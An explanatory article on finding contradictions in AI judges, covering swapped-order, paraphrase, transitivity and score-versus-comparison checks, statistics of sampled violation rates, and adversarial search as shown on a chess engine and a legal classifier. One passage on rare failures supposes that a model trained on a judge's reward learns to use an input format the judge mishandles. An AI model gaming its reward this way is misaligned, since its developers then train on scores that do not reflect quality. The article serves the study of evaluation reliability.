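# Adversarial search and random probing for finding inconsistencies in AI judges

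## AI judges and the checks that expose contradictions

An AI judge is a model, now usually a large language model, that returns a verdict: a score, a label, or a preference between two answers. Developers use AI judges when there is too much material for people to assess and, increasingly, when people could not assess it reliably. In the second case, the judge is hard to test because the tester has no answer key. The tester can still look for verdicts that contradict each other, because at least one of them must be wrong even if nobody knows the right answer.

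*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function that takes the material under evaluation and a context containing the instructions, criteria and any worked examples. The judge typically returns a score when given one item (pointwise evaluation), picks the better item or declares a tie when given two (pairwise evaluation), and can produce a ranking when given more. Because the same model can perform all three tasks, its scores can contradict its comparisons.

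### Where AI judges work

AI judges are most visibly used in benchmarks. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes two popular ones. On MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn prompts, the judge rates answers from 1 to 10. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and these comparisons determine the model's leaderboard rank.

A judge can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards high-scoring outputs. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for a response y to a prompt x as r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where s is the judge's score on rubric criterion cₖ and wₖ is that criterion's weight. A wrong score on one criterion therefore changes the reward the model is trained on. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, add two other uses for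 judges, data curation and "deployment gates", which are tests that a model or prompt must pass before release.

Content moderation is a newer use of AI judges. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years to enforce the rules on its apps. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, is preparing guidance for the whole industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks the public, among other things, how to test and audit such systems.

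### The limits of human labels

Researchers usually test an AI judge by counting how often it agrees with human verdicts on a set of items. This treats the human verdicts as a gold standard, but they are somewhat unreliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement among annotators of only 63% on MT-Bench and 66% on another well-known dataset. It adds that annotators overlook errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs.

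Raw agreement with human labels also overstates how good a judge is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that one that matched 85% of the human labels on MT-Bench had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa corrects for matches expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built predictors that used only surface form and reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, so a judge could match that many without assessing quality at all.

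More careful labelling might fix these faults, but it cannot help where people cannot determine the right verdict. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives several such cases. Chess engines evaluate positions better than any human player. Nobody can check a forecast until the forecast date arrives. And if a court jails a suspect because a model predicts that they would commit a new crime, nobody will ever learn whether they would have.

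### The rule behind a consistency check

Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists for every input, even if it is out of reach. Write f for the model, x₁, x₂, … for some inputs and y₁, y₂, … for the true answers. A consistency check pairs two relations. P is a relation among inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation among answers, chosen so that whenever P holds among the inputs, Q must hold among the true answers. The model is consistent with respect to the check if, for all inputs,

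P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Suppose a tester finds inputs for which P holds but the model's verdicts break Q. Q would hold if every verdict were correct, so at least one verdict is wrong, though the argument doesn't show which. For example, a team can't win the 2026 football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecaster answered 50% and 40%, a tester could tell before the tournament began that at least one of those answers was wrong.

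A violation is a set of inputs on which a judge's verdicts break a check. One violation shows that the judge is inconsistent, but proving that none exists is computationally intractable for most properties of interest. Fluri and colleagues mostly use "hard" rules, which have no exceptions. This means they miss some inconsistencies, but each violation they find is a real error.

Software engineers have used the same idea, called metamorphic testing, since the late 1990s to test programs whose correct output nobody can supply. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) argues that it suits language models well because they are so sensitive to phrasing that testers may need millions of inputs to gain real confidence in them, and labelled answers rarely exist on that scale.

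### The main checks on a judge

The swapped-order check tests whether a judge that prefers the first of two summaries still prefers that summary when it comes second. Feng and colleagues code a verdict as 1, 0 or −1, so a consistent judge's verdicts on the two orders are negatives of each other.

Paraphrasing the input should not change an AI judge's verdict. Fluri and colleagues asked models for the probability that Cavendish bananas would fall below half of global banana exports by 2035, then reworded the question and asked again. The two probabilities should match.

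Some checks make a case worse and require that the verdict not become more favourable. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions, then made the suspect's record worse by adding earlier crimes or by turning a misdemeanour into a felony. In some cases the model refused bail on the lighter record and granted it on the heavier one. Ludwick and Hsiao's example for a toxicity judge takes a dry report on a neighbourhood energy programme and adds a sentence that belittles the residents' association without swearing. The toxicity score must not fall. Checks like these can be written as recipes, which are general instructions for how to change an input and what effect the change should have on the verdict. Extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage, so applying a recipe to a given judge always requires an argument that it fits that judge's criterion.

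Under **transitivity**, a judge that prefers essay A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) also counts contradictory ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie. It attributes most of the violations it found to ties. These are less serious than a cycle, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because a tie may mean only that the judge could not detect a small difference, and two small differences can add up to one it can detect.

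**Scores against comparisons.** An answer with the higher score should win when the judge sees both answers together. Take a judge that marks essays out of ten. It reads them separately and gives A an 8 and B a 6, but prefers B when it sees the two side by side. The relation P is simply that all three calls concern the same two essays under the same criterion, and Q is that the higher-scoring essay wins. Now go through the possibilities:

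- If A is really better, the comparison is wrong.
- If B is really better, the scores are in the wrong order, so the 8 is too high, the 6 is too low, or both.
- If the essays are equally good, the comparison is wrong and so is at least one of the scores.

The judge has made an error in every case. A tester can establish this without reading either essay, but cannot tell where the error is.

### Tolerance and the noise floor

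Some mismatches matter less than others. Wang and colleagues' strict definition also treats equal scores as a mismatch if the judge then prefers one item of the pair. But two essays that deserve 7.4 and 6.6 would both get a 7 on a whole-number scale, and a judge that then prefers the first has made no error. Wang and colleagues attribute most conflicts between scores and comparisons to coarse scales.

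Testers therefore allow discrepancies up to a set tolerance. Ludwick and Hsiao write the toxicity check as s_aug ≥ s_base − ε, which means the augmented text may score at most ε below the original. With ε at 0.5, a drop from 4.0 to 3.7 passes, but a drop from 4.0 to 3.0 is a violation. In the essay example, a tester who allows a one-point difference would still count the 8 and the 6 as a violation, but not a 7 and a 6.

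A tolerance also allows for rules that hold only approximately. A chess engine's evaluation should hardly change after a player makes the move the engine recommends, but each move settles a little uncertainty, and Fluri and colleagues do not count the resulting small shifts as failures. The choice of tolerance can greatly change the number of violations, so a violation rate is hard to interpret without it. When they rotated and mirrored positions without pawns, which does not change their value, the engine's evaluations (on a scale from −1 to 1) differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in only 0.6%.

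Part of any discrepancy may be random. The noise floor is how often, or how far, verdicts change when a tester resubmits the same input. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which switches off deliberate random sampling, does not bring the noise floor to zero. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on identical items at temperature zero, with the model version fixed. Between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The flips were concentrated on close calls. On the items where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed at all, its flip rate was around 40%. Ayyagari suspects the flips come from how cloud services batch and route requests, but did not isolate the cause.

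In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) defines the flip rate on an item as the share of repeated runs whose verdict differs from the most common one. If 43 of 50 runs favour A and 7 favour B, the flip rate is 14%. Yagubyan measured a similar average for two small OpenAI models at their default temperature, on pairs chosen to be close.

Noise of this kind can produce violations by itself. Suppose a judge departs from its usual choice on a pair in one run out of twenty, and order has no effect on its choice. A tester who submits the pair once in each order will still see a contradiction 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Testers can address this by repeating calls. Ayyagari recommends at least five re-runs, while Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed eleven, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

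It also helps to run a control for randomness. Fluri and colleagues repeated their paraphrase test with the same question asked four times, and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the violations above their tolerance of 0.2. A violation caused by noise is still an error, since two different verdicts on one input cannot both be right. But averaging over repeated calls can reduce such errors, while it will not remove a steady bias.

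### Consistency is not correctness

A judge that is always correct passes every valid check, but a very poor judge can pass them too. For example, a judge that gives everything the same score and calls every comparison a tie passes the swapped-order and paraphrase checks. Its preferences are transitive, and its scores never contradict its comparisons. It even passes the toxicity check as written above, because its score never falls.

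Chen and colleagues compare this constant judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They define invariance as the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it, and sensitivity as the probability that a verdict changes after an edit that should change it. The constant judge scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, and they prove that in general neither quantity limits the other.

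Real judges show a milder form of the same fault. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims to go further beyond their evidence, and human annotators confirmed the direction of each change. At settings where invariance was at least 0.90, the seven judges they compared averaged 0.945 on invariance but only 0.319 on sensitivity.

Other bad judges pass some checks and fail others. One that always picks the first answer has a noise floor of zero, as Norman and colleagues point out, but fails the swapped-order check on every pair. One that ranked essays only by word count would pass both the swapped-order and transitivity checks without any violations.

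Consistency and accuracy tend to go together. Across thirteen judges, Feng and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 between how consistent a judge was when the order of the responses was swapped and its results on two benchmarks with known answers. But *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that the comparisons that produce most of the inconsistencies often matter least for getting a ranking right. Both findings concern using a judge's violation rate to grade it. They do not affect the proof that an individual violation contains an error.

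### Choosing the inputs

The tester must choose which inputs to run a check on. In random probing, the tester draws them from a fixed set or generator, regardless of how the judge answered earlier ones. In adversarial search, the tester uses earlier verdicts or the judge's internals to choose each new input, with the aim of making violations larger or more frequent.

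## Probing a judge with sampled test pairs

Random probing works like an opinion poll. It measures how often the judge's verdicts fail a consistency check on a sample of inputs.

### The steps of a sampled test

The tester first draws base items and applies one fixed transformation to all of them. The transformation can come from a ready-made library, such as the Judge Reliability Harness. The judge then gives a verdict on each version, and the tester counts the items whose two verdicts fail the consistency check. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) started with 620 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark whose questions have objectively correct answers, and swapped the order of the answers in each pair. They tested four small judges. On 534 usable pairs, the most consistent judge changed its preferred answer 168 times (31.5%) and the least consistent 269 times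 (50.4%).

As a control for noise, 100 pairs were submitted again in the original order, and no verdict changed. Swapping the order within each pair changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge, so noise cannot explain those changes.

The other 86 pairs dropped out because at least one judge did not return a usable verdict in both orders. The rates therefore describe only the pairs for which all four judges did so. Flips may be more or less common among the excluded pairs.

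### A confidence interval for the rate

Suppose a tester draws 400 pairs and finds 12 violations. The observed rate, p̂, is 12/400, or 3%. Another 400 pairs from the same source would probably give a slightly different figure, so the tester should report a range. The textbook 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

which gives 3% ± 1.7 points, or 1.3% to 4.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this formula fails in small samples and when the rate is close to 0 or 1. If the tester finds no violations, for instance, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if 400 pairs had proved the judge perfect.

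*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several alternatives on synthetic and real data and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes. With z = 1.96, it is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 12 violations in 400 pairs, the interval has a centre of 3.4% and a half-width of 1.7 points, so it runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, with the upper end three times the lower.

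Both formulas assume the pairs are independent, but often they are not. MT-Bench has 2,400 comparisons but only 80 questions, and a judge that misunderstands one question may contradict itself on many pairs that share it. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model evaluations, reports that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as dividing the sample size by nine. The 400 pairs would be only as informative as about 44 independent ones, and the interval would run from under 1% to about 13%.

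In Yagubyan's repeated runs, GPT-4o-mini made 1,450 comparisons, 50 on each of 29 questions, and its average flip rate was 13.3%. The interval around that average runs from 7.7% to 19.4%, though the margin of error would be under two percentage points if the comparisons were independent. Half the questions had flip rates of 4% or less, so the average depends heavily on a few unstable ones. Narrowing the interval would take more questions, since more runs on the same 29 would barely change it.

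### Reversals when the order changes

Feng and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind on thirteen judges. They collected 650 questions with six answers each, which gives 15 pairs per question, and submitted every pair in both orders. Their measure of **intra-pair instability** is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree:

IPI(Q) = (1/15) × Σ 1[yᵢⱼ ≠ −yⱼᵢ], summed over the 15 pairs.

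Here yᵢⱼ is the verdict, coded as before, when answer i comes first and answer j second. The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A judge's overall score is the average over all the questions.

The test used two sets of answers. In the easy set, six models of very different ability answered each question. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they were much closer in quality. The most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. The rates were 14.3% and 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat, and 22.1% and 57.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's abstract gives a figure of "nearly a quarter" for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat on difficult cases, which doesn't match GPT-5-Chat's 43.6%.

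How close the answers are seems to matter more than which model wrote them. When Feng and colleagues replaced the hard answers with ones from a Qwen model of similar ability, the result for the one judge they retested changed only from 38.8% to 38.6%.

Harder material affects judges differently, however. Norman and colleagues ran the swapped-order check on sixteen judges and found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The choice of benchmark can therefore change which judge looks more consistent.

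### Scores that conflict with comparisons

Wang and colleagues tested whether judges' scores agree with their comparisons on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. They balanced the pairs so that every score level was equally common. Their **conflict ratio** is the share of pairs on which the scores and the comparison disagree. They use the strict definition of disagreement, which also counts pairs where the judge gives both answers the same score but then prefers one.

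In the transitivity test, the judge compared every pair in each set of k answers. The **non-transitivity ratio** is the share of sets with at least one contradictory triple, either a cycle or a contradictory tie. The table gives the results for judges scoring on a five-point scale, all of which are now old models.

| Judge | Conflict ratio | Non-transitivity ratio, sets of 4 | Non-transitivity ratio, sets of 5 |
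|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 11.7% | 24.3% |

The last column is higher mainly because a set of five answers contains ten triples, while a set of four contains four. If Llama-3.1-70B contradicts itself on 1.9% of triples, independently, about 7% of sets of four and 17% of sets of five would contain a contradiction, which is close to what Wang and colleagues observed. The same judge's violation rate is therefore 2%, 7% or 15%, depending on whether it is measured over triples, sets of four or sets of five, and transitivity figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same unit.

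Order bias also affects these figures. Wang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. A judge swayed by order will therefore produce many ties, some of which will count as transitivity violations.

The rates also depend on the task. In a separate test on 120 Arena-Hard questions, Wang and colleagues asked judges about factuality, coherence and helpfulness one at a time. Averaged over the three criteria, Llama-3.1-70B's conflict ratio was 52.2%, and its non-transitivity ratio for sets of four was 44.7%, about six times the figure in the table.

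### How far a judge is from any consistent ranking

Counting contradictory sets does not show how much of a judge's output would have to change to make it consistent. Feng and colleagues measure this with **total-order violation**:

TOV(Q) = min over rankings O of Σ 1[yᵢⱼ ≠ pᵢⱼ], summed over all i ≠ j.

O can be any ranking of the six answers, with ties allowed, and pᵢⱼ is the verdict it implies. The judge gives 30 verdicts per question, one for each pair in each order, and TOV is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking. If the answers have a true ranking, the judge has made at least that many errors.

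In practice, TOV adds little to IPI. When a judge contradicts itself on a pair after the order of the answers is reversed, at least one of the two verdicts must change, so TOV is at least 15 × IPI. On the hard answers, these contradictions account for 3.75 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's TOV of 4.08 and 6.54 of GPT-5-Chat's 6.70. Cycles and other contradictions between pairs account for the rest.

### Contradictions that the average hides

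Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, examined how transitivity violations are spread across documents. They had four judges compare every pair of eight machine-written summaries of each of 30 news articles on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so each judge's comparisons covered 1,680 triples per criterion.

On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one. Across all four criteria, the share of articles with a cycle reached 67%. On the worst article, 30.4% of Mistral Small's triples were cycles, compared with an average of 25% for a judge that decided every comparison by coin toss.

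Each article has 56 triples, so a large share of articles can contain a cycle even when cycles are rare. On coherence, 0.8% of Llama-3.1-70B's triples were cycles. If these had fallen at random, about 36% of articles would have had at least one, and 33% did. Mistral Small's cycles were more clearly concentrated. At its rate of 4.1%, random scatter would have put a cycle in about 90% of articles, but only half had one, and a single article had 17 of the roughly 69 cycles. Someone using that judge would learn more from a list of the worst articles than from the average.

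Gupta and Kumar also used split conformal prediction to estimate how far each individual score could be trusted. They asked the judges to score summaries from 1 to 5 and used half of the data to find a margin, q, large enough to cover at least 90% of the gaps between the judge's score and the human one. For the other half, they replaced each judge's score with the set of all scores within q of it. On average, such a set contains the human score at least 90% of the time.

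The sets for fluency and consistency usually covered almost the whole scale, so the judges' scores were little help in predicting the human ones. For relevance, the sets averaged about three of the five possible scores. Gupta and Kumar propose using the width of the set as a warning sign for individual verdicts, and report a correlation of 0.58 between width and error across all judges and criteria. Within single criteria, however, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34. This is not surprising, since q is the same for every summary that a given judge scores on a given criterion, so the width depends only on how close the score is to the end of the scale. With q = 2, for example, a score of 5 gives a set of three and a score of 3 gives a set of five. The method also needs human scores.

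### Repeating the same input

The simplest sampled test runs the judge again on the same input. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on the same inputs, with sampling switched on. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read on the same scale as kappa. When judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama-3.1-70B to 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Even Qwen3-32B, the most stable judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench items.

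The 38.7% figure implies a high noise floor. Whenever three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagree. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same item therefore disagree at least 26% of the time (two thirds of 38.7%). A tester who submitted each order once would find contradictions on about a quarter of the test pairs even if order had no effect.

Switching sampling off should remove much of this noise. Haldar and Hockenmaier advise against it because it lowered the judges' agreement with human labels, but the drop was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the typical variation between single runs. A majority vote over three runs did better than either option, improving on a single run by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

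As a judge, Qwen 3 8B is repeatable but swayed by order. Norman and colleagues measured its test–retest reliability at 0.992, yet it favored one of the two positions in about 69% of its comparisons. Tests of repeatability and order therefore have to be reported separately.

### What a sampled rate is good for

If the tester draws items at random from a population, the observed violation rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate in that population. Adversarial search cannot provide such an estimate because it favours inputs on which the judge fails.

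Sampled rates also allow fair comparisons if every judge sees the same items. Wang and colleagues used them to test a fix that replaced the judge's single written score with an average of all possible scores on a finer scale, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Llama-3.1-70B's conflict ratio fell from 23.3% to 14.9% on the same pairs, so the new scoring method must account for the change. The same approach can track a judge over time, which is useful because providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues point out.

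Such tests are also cheap. A full run of Feng and colleagues' test takes 19,500 verdicts, which they estimate would cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model and about $82,000 with human annotators.

But the estimate is relevant only to the extent that the sampled pairs resemble the comparisons the judge will make in use. Suppose a company uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. If 10% of its comparisons resemble Feng and colleagues' hard pairs and the rest resemble the easy ones, the expected rate of order reversals is about 9%. If 90% resemble the hard pairs, the expected rate is about 23%. A tester who does not know the mix cannot tell which rate applies.

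### The cost of finding rare violations

If violations occur with probability p, a tester needs 1/p draws on average to find the first one. The search is short when the judge is bad. Llama-3.1-8B reverses itself on 22.1% of Feng and colleagues' easy pairs, so finding a reversal takes about five pairs on average. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reverses itself on 7.2%, the average is about fourteen. Each further tenfold drop in the violation rate makes the search ten times longer, as the table shows. The last column gives the sample size needed to estimate the rate with a margin of error of a quarter of the rate itself, for example 1% ± 0.25 points.

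| True violation rate | Average pairs to find one violation | Pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Pairs to estimate the rate to within a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | about 550 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | about 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | about 61,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | about 615,000 |

Comparing judges also gets harder as inconsistencies become rarer. With a separate sample for each judge, a tester needs about 1,500 pairs per judge for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between inconsistency rates of 3% and 5%. For rates of 0.3% and 0.5%, the tester needs more than 15,000 pairs per judge.

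Each pair needs at least two calls to the judge, or ten if the tester runs each order five times to control for noise. The largest sample in the table, 615,000 pairs, would take about 1.2 million calls without repeats. At the average input length of Feng and colleagues' hard pairs, the input would cost about $350 at the price they assumed, or about $12,000 at the April 2026 list price that Norman and colleagues give for Claude Opus 4.6. Finding that many suitable and reasonably independent pairs is harder than paying for the calls. A judge with a true violation rate of 0.1% would produce only two or three violations on all of MT-Bench.

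More sampling also does little to reveal failures on inputs the sampler rarely produces. The overall violation rate is a weighted average, p = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ is the share of inputs of type t and pₜ is the violation rate on that type. Suppose one input in 10,000 has an unusual format that always makes the judge contradict itself. This format adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, and a sample of 400 will miss it 96% of the time. The failure could still matter a great deal if the judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. A model that earns high scores with the format will learn to use it more often, so the inputs will no longer resemble the tester's sample.

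A tester who suspects that a judge is inconsistent on a particular type of input can sample that type more heavily and then reweight the results to estimate the overall rate of inconsistency. This works only for types that the tester has thought of.

A tester could also try to predict where the judge will fail. Shaik and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether swapping the answers would change a judge's verdict, using the judge's internal activations just before its verdict on the first order. Given one pair that flipped and one that did not, the classifiers ranked the flipping pair as riskier 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 50% for guessing. They worked about as well on MT-Bench without retraining. A tester could use such predictions to decide which pairs to submit in the second order, although the test would then no longer be random probing.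 Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many calls this would save.

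## Searching for individual inputs, and how many more violations it finds

In adversarial search, the tester keeps the inputs on which the judge contradicted itself most, or came closest to doing so. The tester then changes them slightly and submits them again, so more of the calls go to the kinds of input on which the judge is weak.

Most measurements of how much search helps come from systems older and simpler than today's AI judges: classifiers that made decisions from tables of personal data (2017 to 2022), Go programs (2022), and a chess engine and a legal classifier (2023). None of them graded essays or compared chatbot answers, but all gave verdicts that could be checked for consistency. In some cases, researchers gave search and random probing the same budget.

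### How a search works

A search needs an objective, a set of permitted moves, a selection rule and a budget.

The objective measures the size of the contradiction. For a judge that scores essays, it could be the difference between an essay's score and its paraphrase's score. A graded objective is much more useful than a yes-or-no one because it lets the search build on near misses. If the tolerance is 0.5 and the judge gives 7.0 and 7.3, there is no violation, but that essay is a better starting point than one whose two scores are identical. Most near misses don't show up if the judge returns only whole numbers, or only "A" or "B". The tester can recover some of them from the probability the judge assigns to each verdict, if the provider exposes it, or from how often each verdict comes up in repeated runs.

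Permitted moves are the changes the search may make. Some moves replace the base input with a different one. These can change the right answer, because the check compares the new input only with its own transformed copy. For instance, moving a knight alters the value of a chess position, but the new position and its rotation still have the same value. Other moves change the transformation, for example by trying a new paraphrase. These must keep the two inputs equivalent, since otherwise a difference between the verdicts is not evidence of inconsistency. They also need more checking, because a search for large differences will favour any paraphrase that changes the meaning along with the verdict.

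The selection rule determines which inputs the search builds on. Keeping only the worst few gives fast progress but tends to confine the search to the neighbourhood of one failure. The budget is the total number of calls to the judge, including those spent on inputs that the search later discards. In outline:

```
batch = random starting inputs
found = empty list
while budget remains:
    for each x in batch:
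        gap(x) = size of contradiction between judge(x) and judge(transform(x))
        if gap(x) > tolerance: add x to found
    parents = the inputs in batch with the largest gaps
    batch = parents altered by permitted moves
merge near-duplicates in found, then re-run the rest to confirm them
```

If the last line of the loop drew fresh inputs at random instead, the same program would perform random probing.

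### Evolving chess positions

The best-known comparison is an experiment by Fluri and colleagues on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), using a neural network and a tree search through possible moves. How well it plays depends largely on the size of the tree, counted in nodes. The sampled tests described earlier used 400 nodes, and the comparison with adversarial search used 1,600.

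One reader of Fluri and colleagues' blog post objected that Leela might not be superhuman with so few nodes, but withdrew the objection after a private exchange with one of them. They cited a rough estimate that a 2021 version with 1,000 nodes would have a human Elo rating of about 3,300, while no human player has reached 2,900.

The comparison used the board-rotation check, limited to 180° turns of boards without pawns or castling rights. Fluri and colleagues searched for failures with an evolutionary algorithm, which treats test inputs as a population and breeds from the most promising ones. They began with 1,000 random boards, each with the same four pieces for both sides. A board's fitness was the difference between Leela's evaluations of the board and of its rotated copy. They then repeated these steps:

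1. Choose parents by "tournament selection", which in its usual form means drawing part of the population at random (here a tenth) and keeping the fittest board, many times over.
2. Pair the parents and swap a type of piece between them, so that the two knights on one board might change places with the two bishops on the other.
3. Alter each board at random. The algorithm might move a piece to an empty square, make a legal move that captures nothing, replace one type of piece with another for both sides, change whose turn it is, or rotate or mirror the board.

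The search restarted with 1,000 new boards after 20 generations, or sooner if it met a stopping rule. It continued until it had analysed 50,000 positions, the same number as the random method tested. None of the moves adds a pawn or a castling right, so the check stays valid. Leela ran in an almost deterministic mode, which rules out noise as an important source of violations.

The table shows the share of positions above three thresholds, with the approximate number of positions in brackets.

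| Difference in evaluation | Random positions | Evolutionary search | Search relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% (7,500) | 8.9% (4,450) | 0.6 times |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% (200) | about 1% (500) | about 2.5 times |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% (25) | 0.2% to 0.5% (100 to 250) | 4 to 10 times |

Fluri and colleagues report that search finds up to nine times more failures (the ratio of 10 in the table comes from rounded rates). This holds only for large differences. If every difference above 0.05 counts as a failure, search does worse than random sampling. But a difference of 0.05 hardly matters in chess, whereas 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a certain win. One of the search runs also produced a difference greater than 1, larger than any in the random sample.

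The search had to build most of these large violations from smaller ones. At the random rates in the table, a first generation of 1,000 boards would contain, on average, about four differences above 0.25 and half of one above 0.5.

### How fair the chess comparison is

The search and the random sampling may not have used the same test. The search considered only the 180° rotation. In their main sampled test of Leela, Fluri and colleagues applied seven rotations and reflections to each board and recorded the largest difference. They do not state which procedure produced the random figures in this comparison.

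The random boards seem to have been scored with the seven-way test. A search that starts from random boards and favours large differences should raise the share above every threshold, yet the share above 0.05 was lower than for random boards. This would be hard to explain if both methods measured the same thing, but giving each random board seven chances to fail and each evolved board only one would explain it. The random rate of 15.0% is also not far below the 20.2% that the seven-way test gave at 400 nodes, although Leela is considerably more consistent at 1,600.

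If so, the ratio in the table understates the benefit of search. Testing a board in seven ways takes eight evaluations, while testing a single rotation takes two. The random method would have needed 400,000 evaluations to find its 25 large violations, while each run of the search would have found 100 to 250 in 100,000 evaluations. The search would therefore have found 16 to 40 times as many large violations per evaluation.

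The ninefold ratio comes from the best of three search runs, so an average run would give a lower one. Fluri and colleagues describe the variation between runs as small, but the best run found over twice as many violations above 0.5 as the worst. The random count is also uncertain, because it rests on only 25 finds. A repeat could plausibly find anywhere from about 16 to 37.

A more serious problem is that many of the violations come from closely related positions. Twenty full generations use 20,000 positions, so a run of 50,000 may contain as few as three separate populations. Within each population, if every tournament involves 100 of the 1,000 boards, one of the ten fittest boards will win about 65% of the time, and most of the next generation will descend from those ten. A child that differs from its parent only in the position of one knight may well fail for the same reason, but it counts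 as another violation.

The algorithm can count the same violation twice. One of the mutations rotates a board by 180°, which produces the copy that Leela has already evaluated, so the test on the child compares the same two evaluations again. Swapping pieces usually changes the board first, which should make exact repeats uncommon, but Fluri and colleagues describe no step for removing them or for grouping near-copies. The spread between runs also suggests that the violations came in groups of similar boards. If they were independent and averaged 150 per run, the count would typically vary by about 12 from run to run, but the actual counts ranged from about 100 to 250.

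The experiment therefore shows that search finds large contradictions much more often than random sampling, but the factor of nine means little outside this experiment. The factor can vary widely. In an earlier blog post, Fluri and colleagues reported up to 40 times more strong failures, based on rates of 0.4% for search and 0.01% for random sampling. That search rate is within the range of the later runs, so nearly all of the change from 40 to 9 comes from the random rate. A rate of 0.01% would be five positions in a sample of 50,000.

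### Using the judge's internals

The evolutionary search needed only Leela's evaluations. A tester who can also look inside the judge may find violations with much less effort. Fluri and colleagues tested this on a classifier that reads the facts of a legal case and predicts whether a state breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The classifier uses a version of BERT, a small language model, to encode each fact separately. An attention layer then weights each fact, and the verdict depends most on the facts with the largest weights. The classifier was right on about 82% of test cases.

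Paraphrasing one fact in a case should not change the verdict. To test this, Fluri and colleagues picked ten facts at random from each of 500 cases and tried three paraphrases of each fact, changing one fact at a time. In the guided version, they paraphrased only the fact with the largest weight, again three times. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the paraphrases, and Fluri and colleagues checked by hand that the meaning had not changed.

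Random paraphrases flipped the verdict only when the predicted probability of a breach was close to 50%. Paraphrasing the most heavily weighted fact flipped 50% of the "no breach" verdicts and 7% of the "breach" verdicts. This guided test used a tenth as many paraphrases per case as the random one, and choosing the fact took no extra calls because the run that produces the original verdict also produces the weights. In their blog post, Fluri and colleagues describe the increase in violations found as "orders of magnitude".

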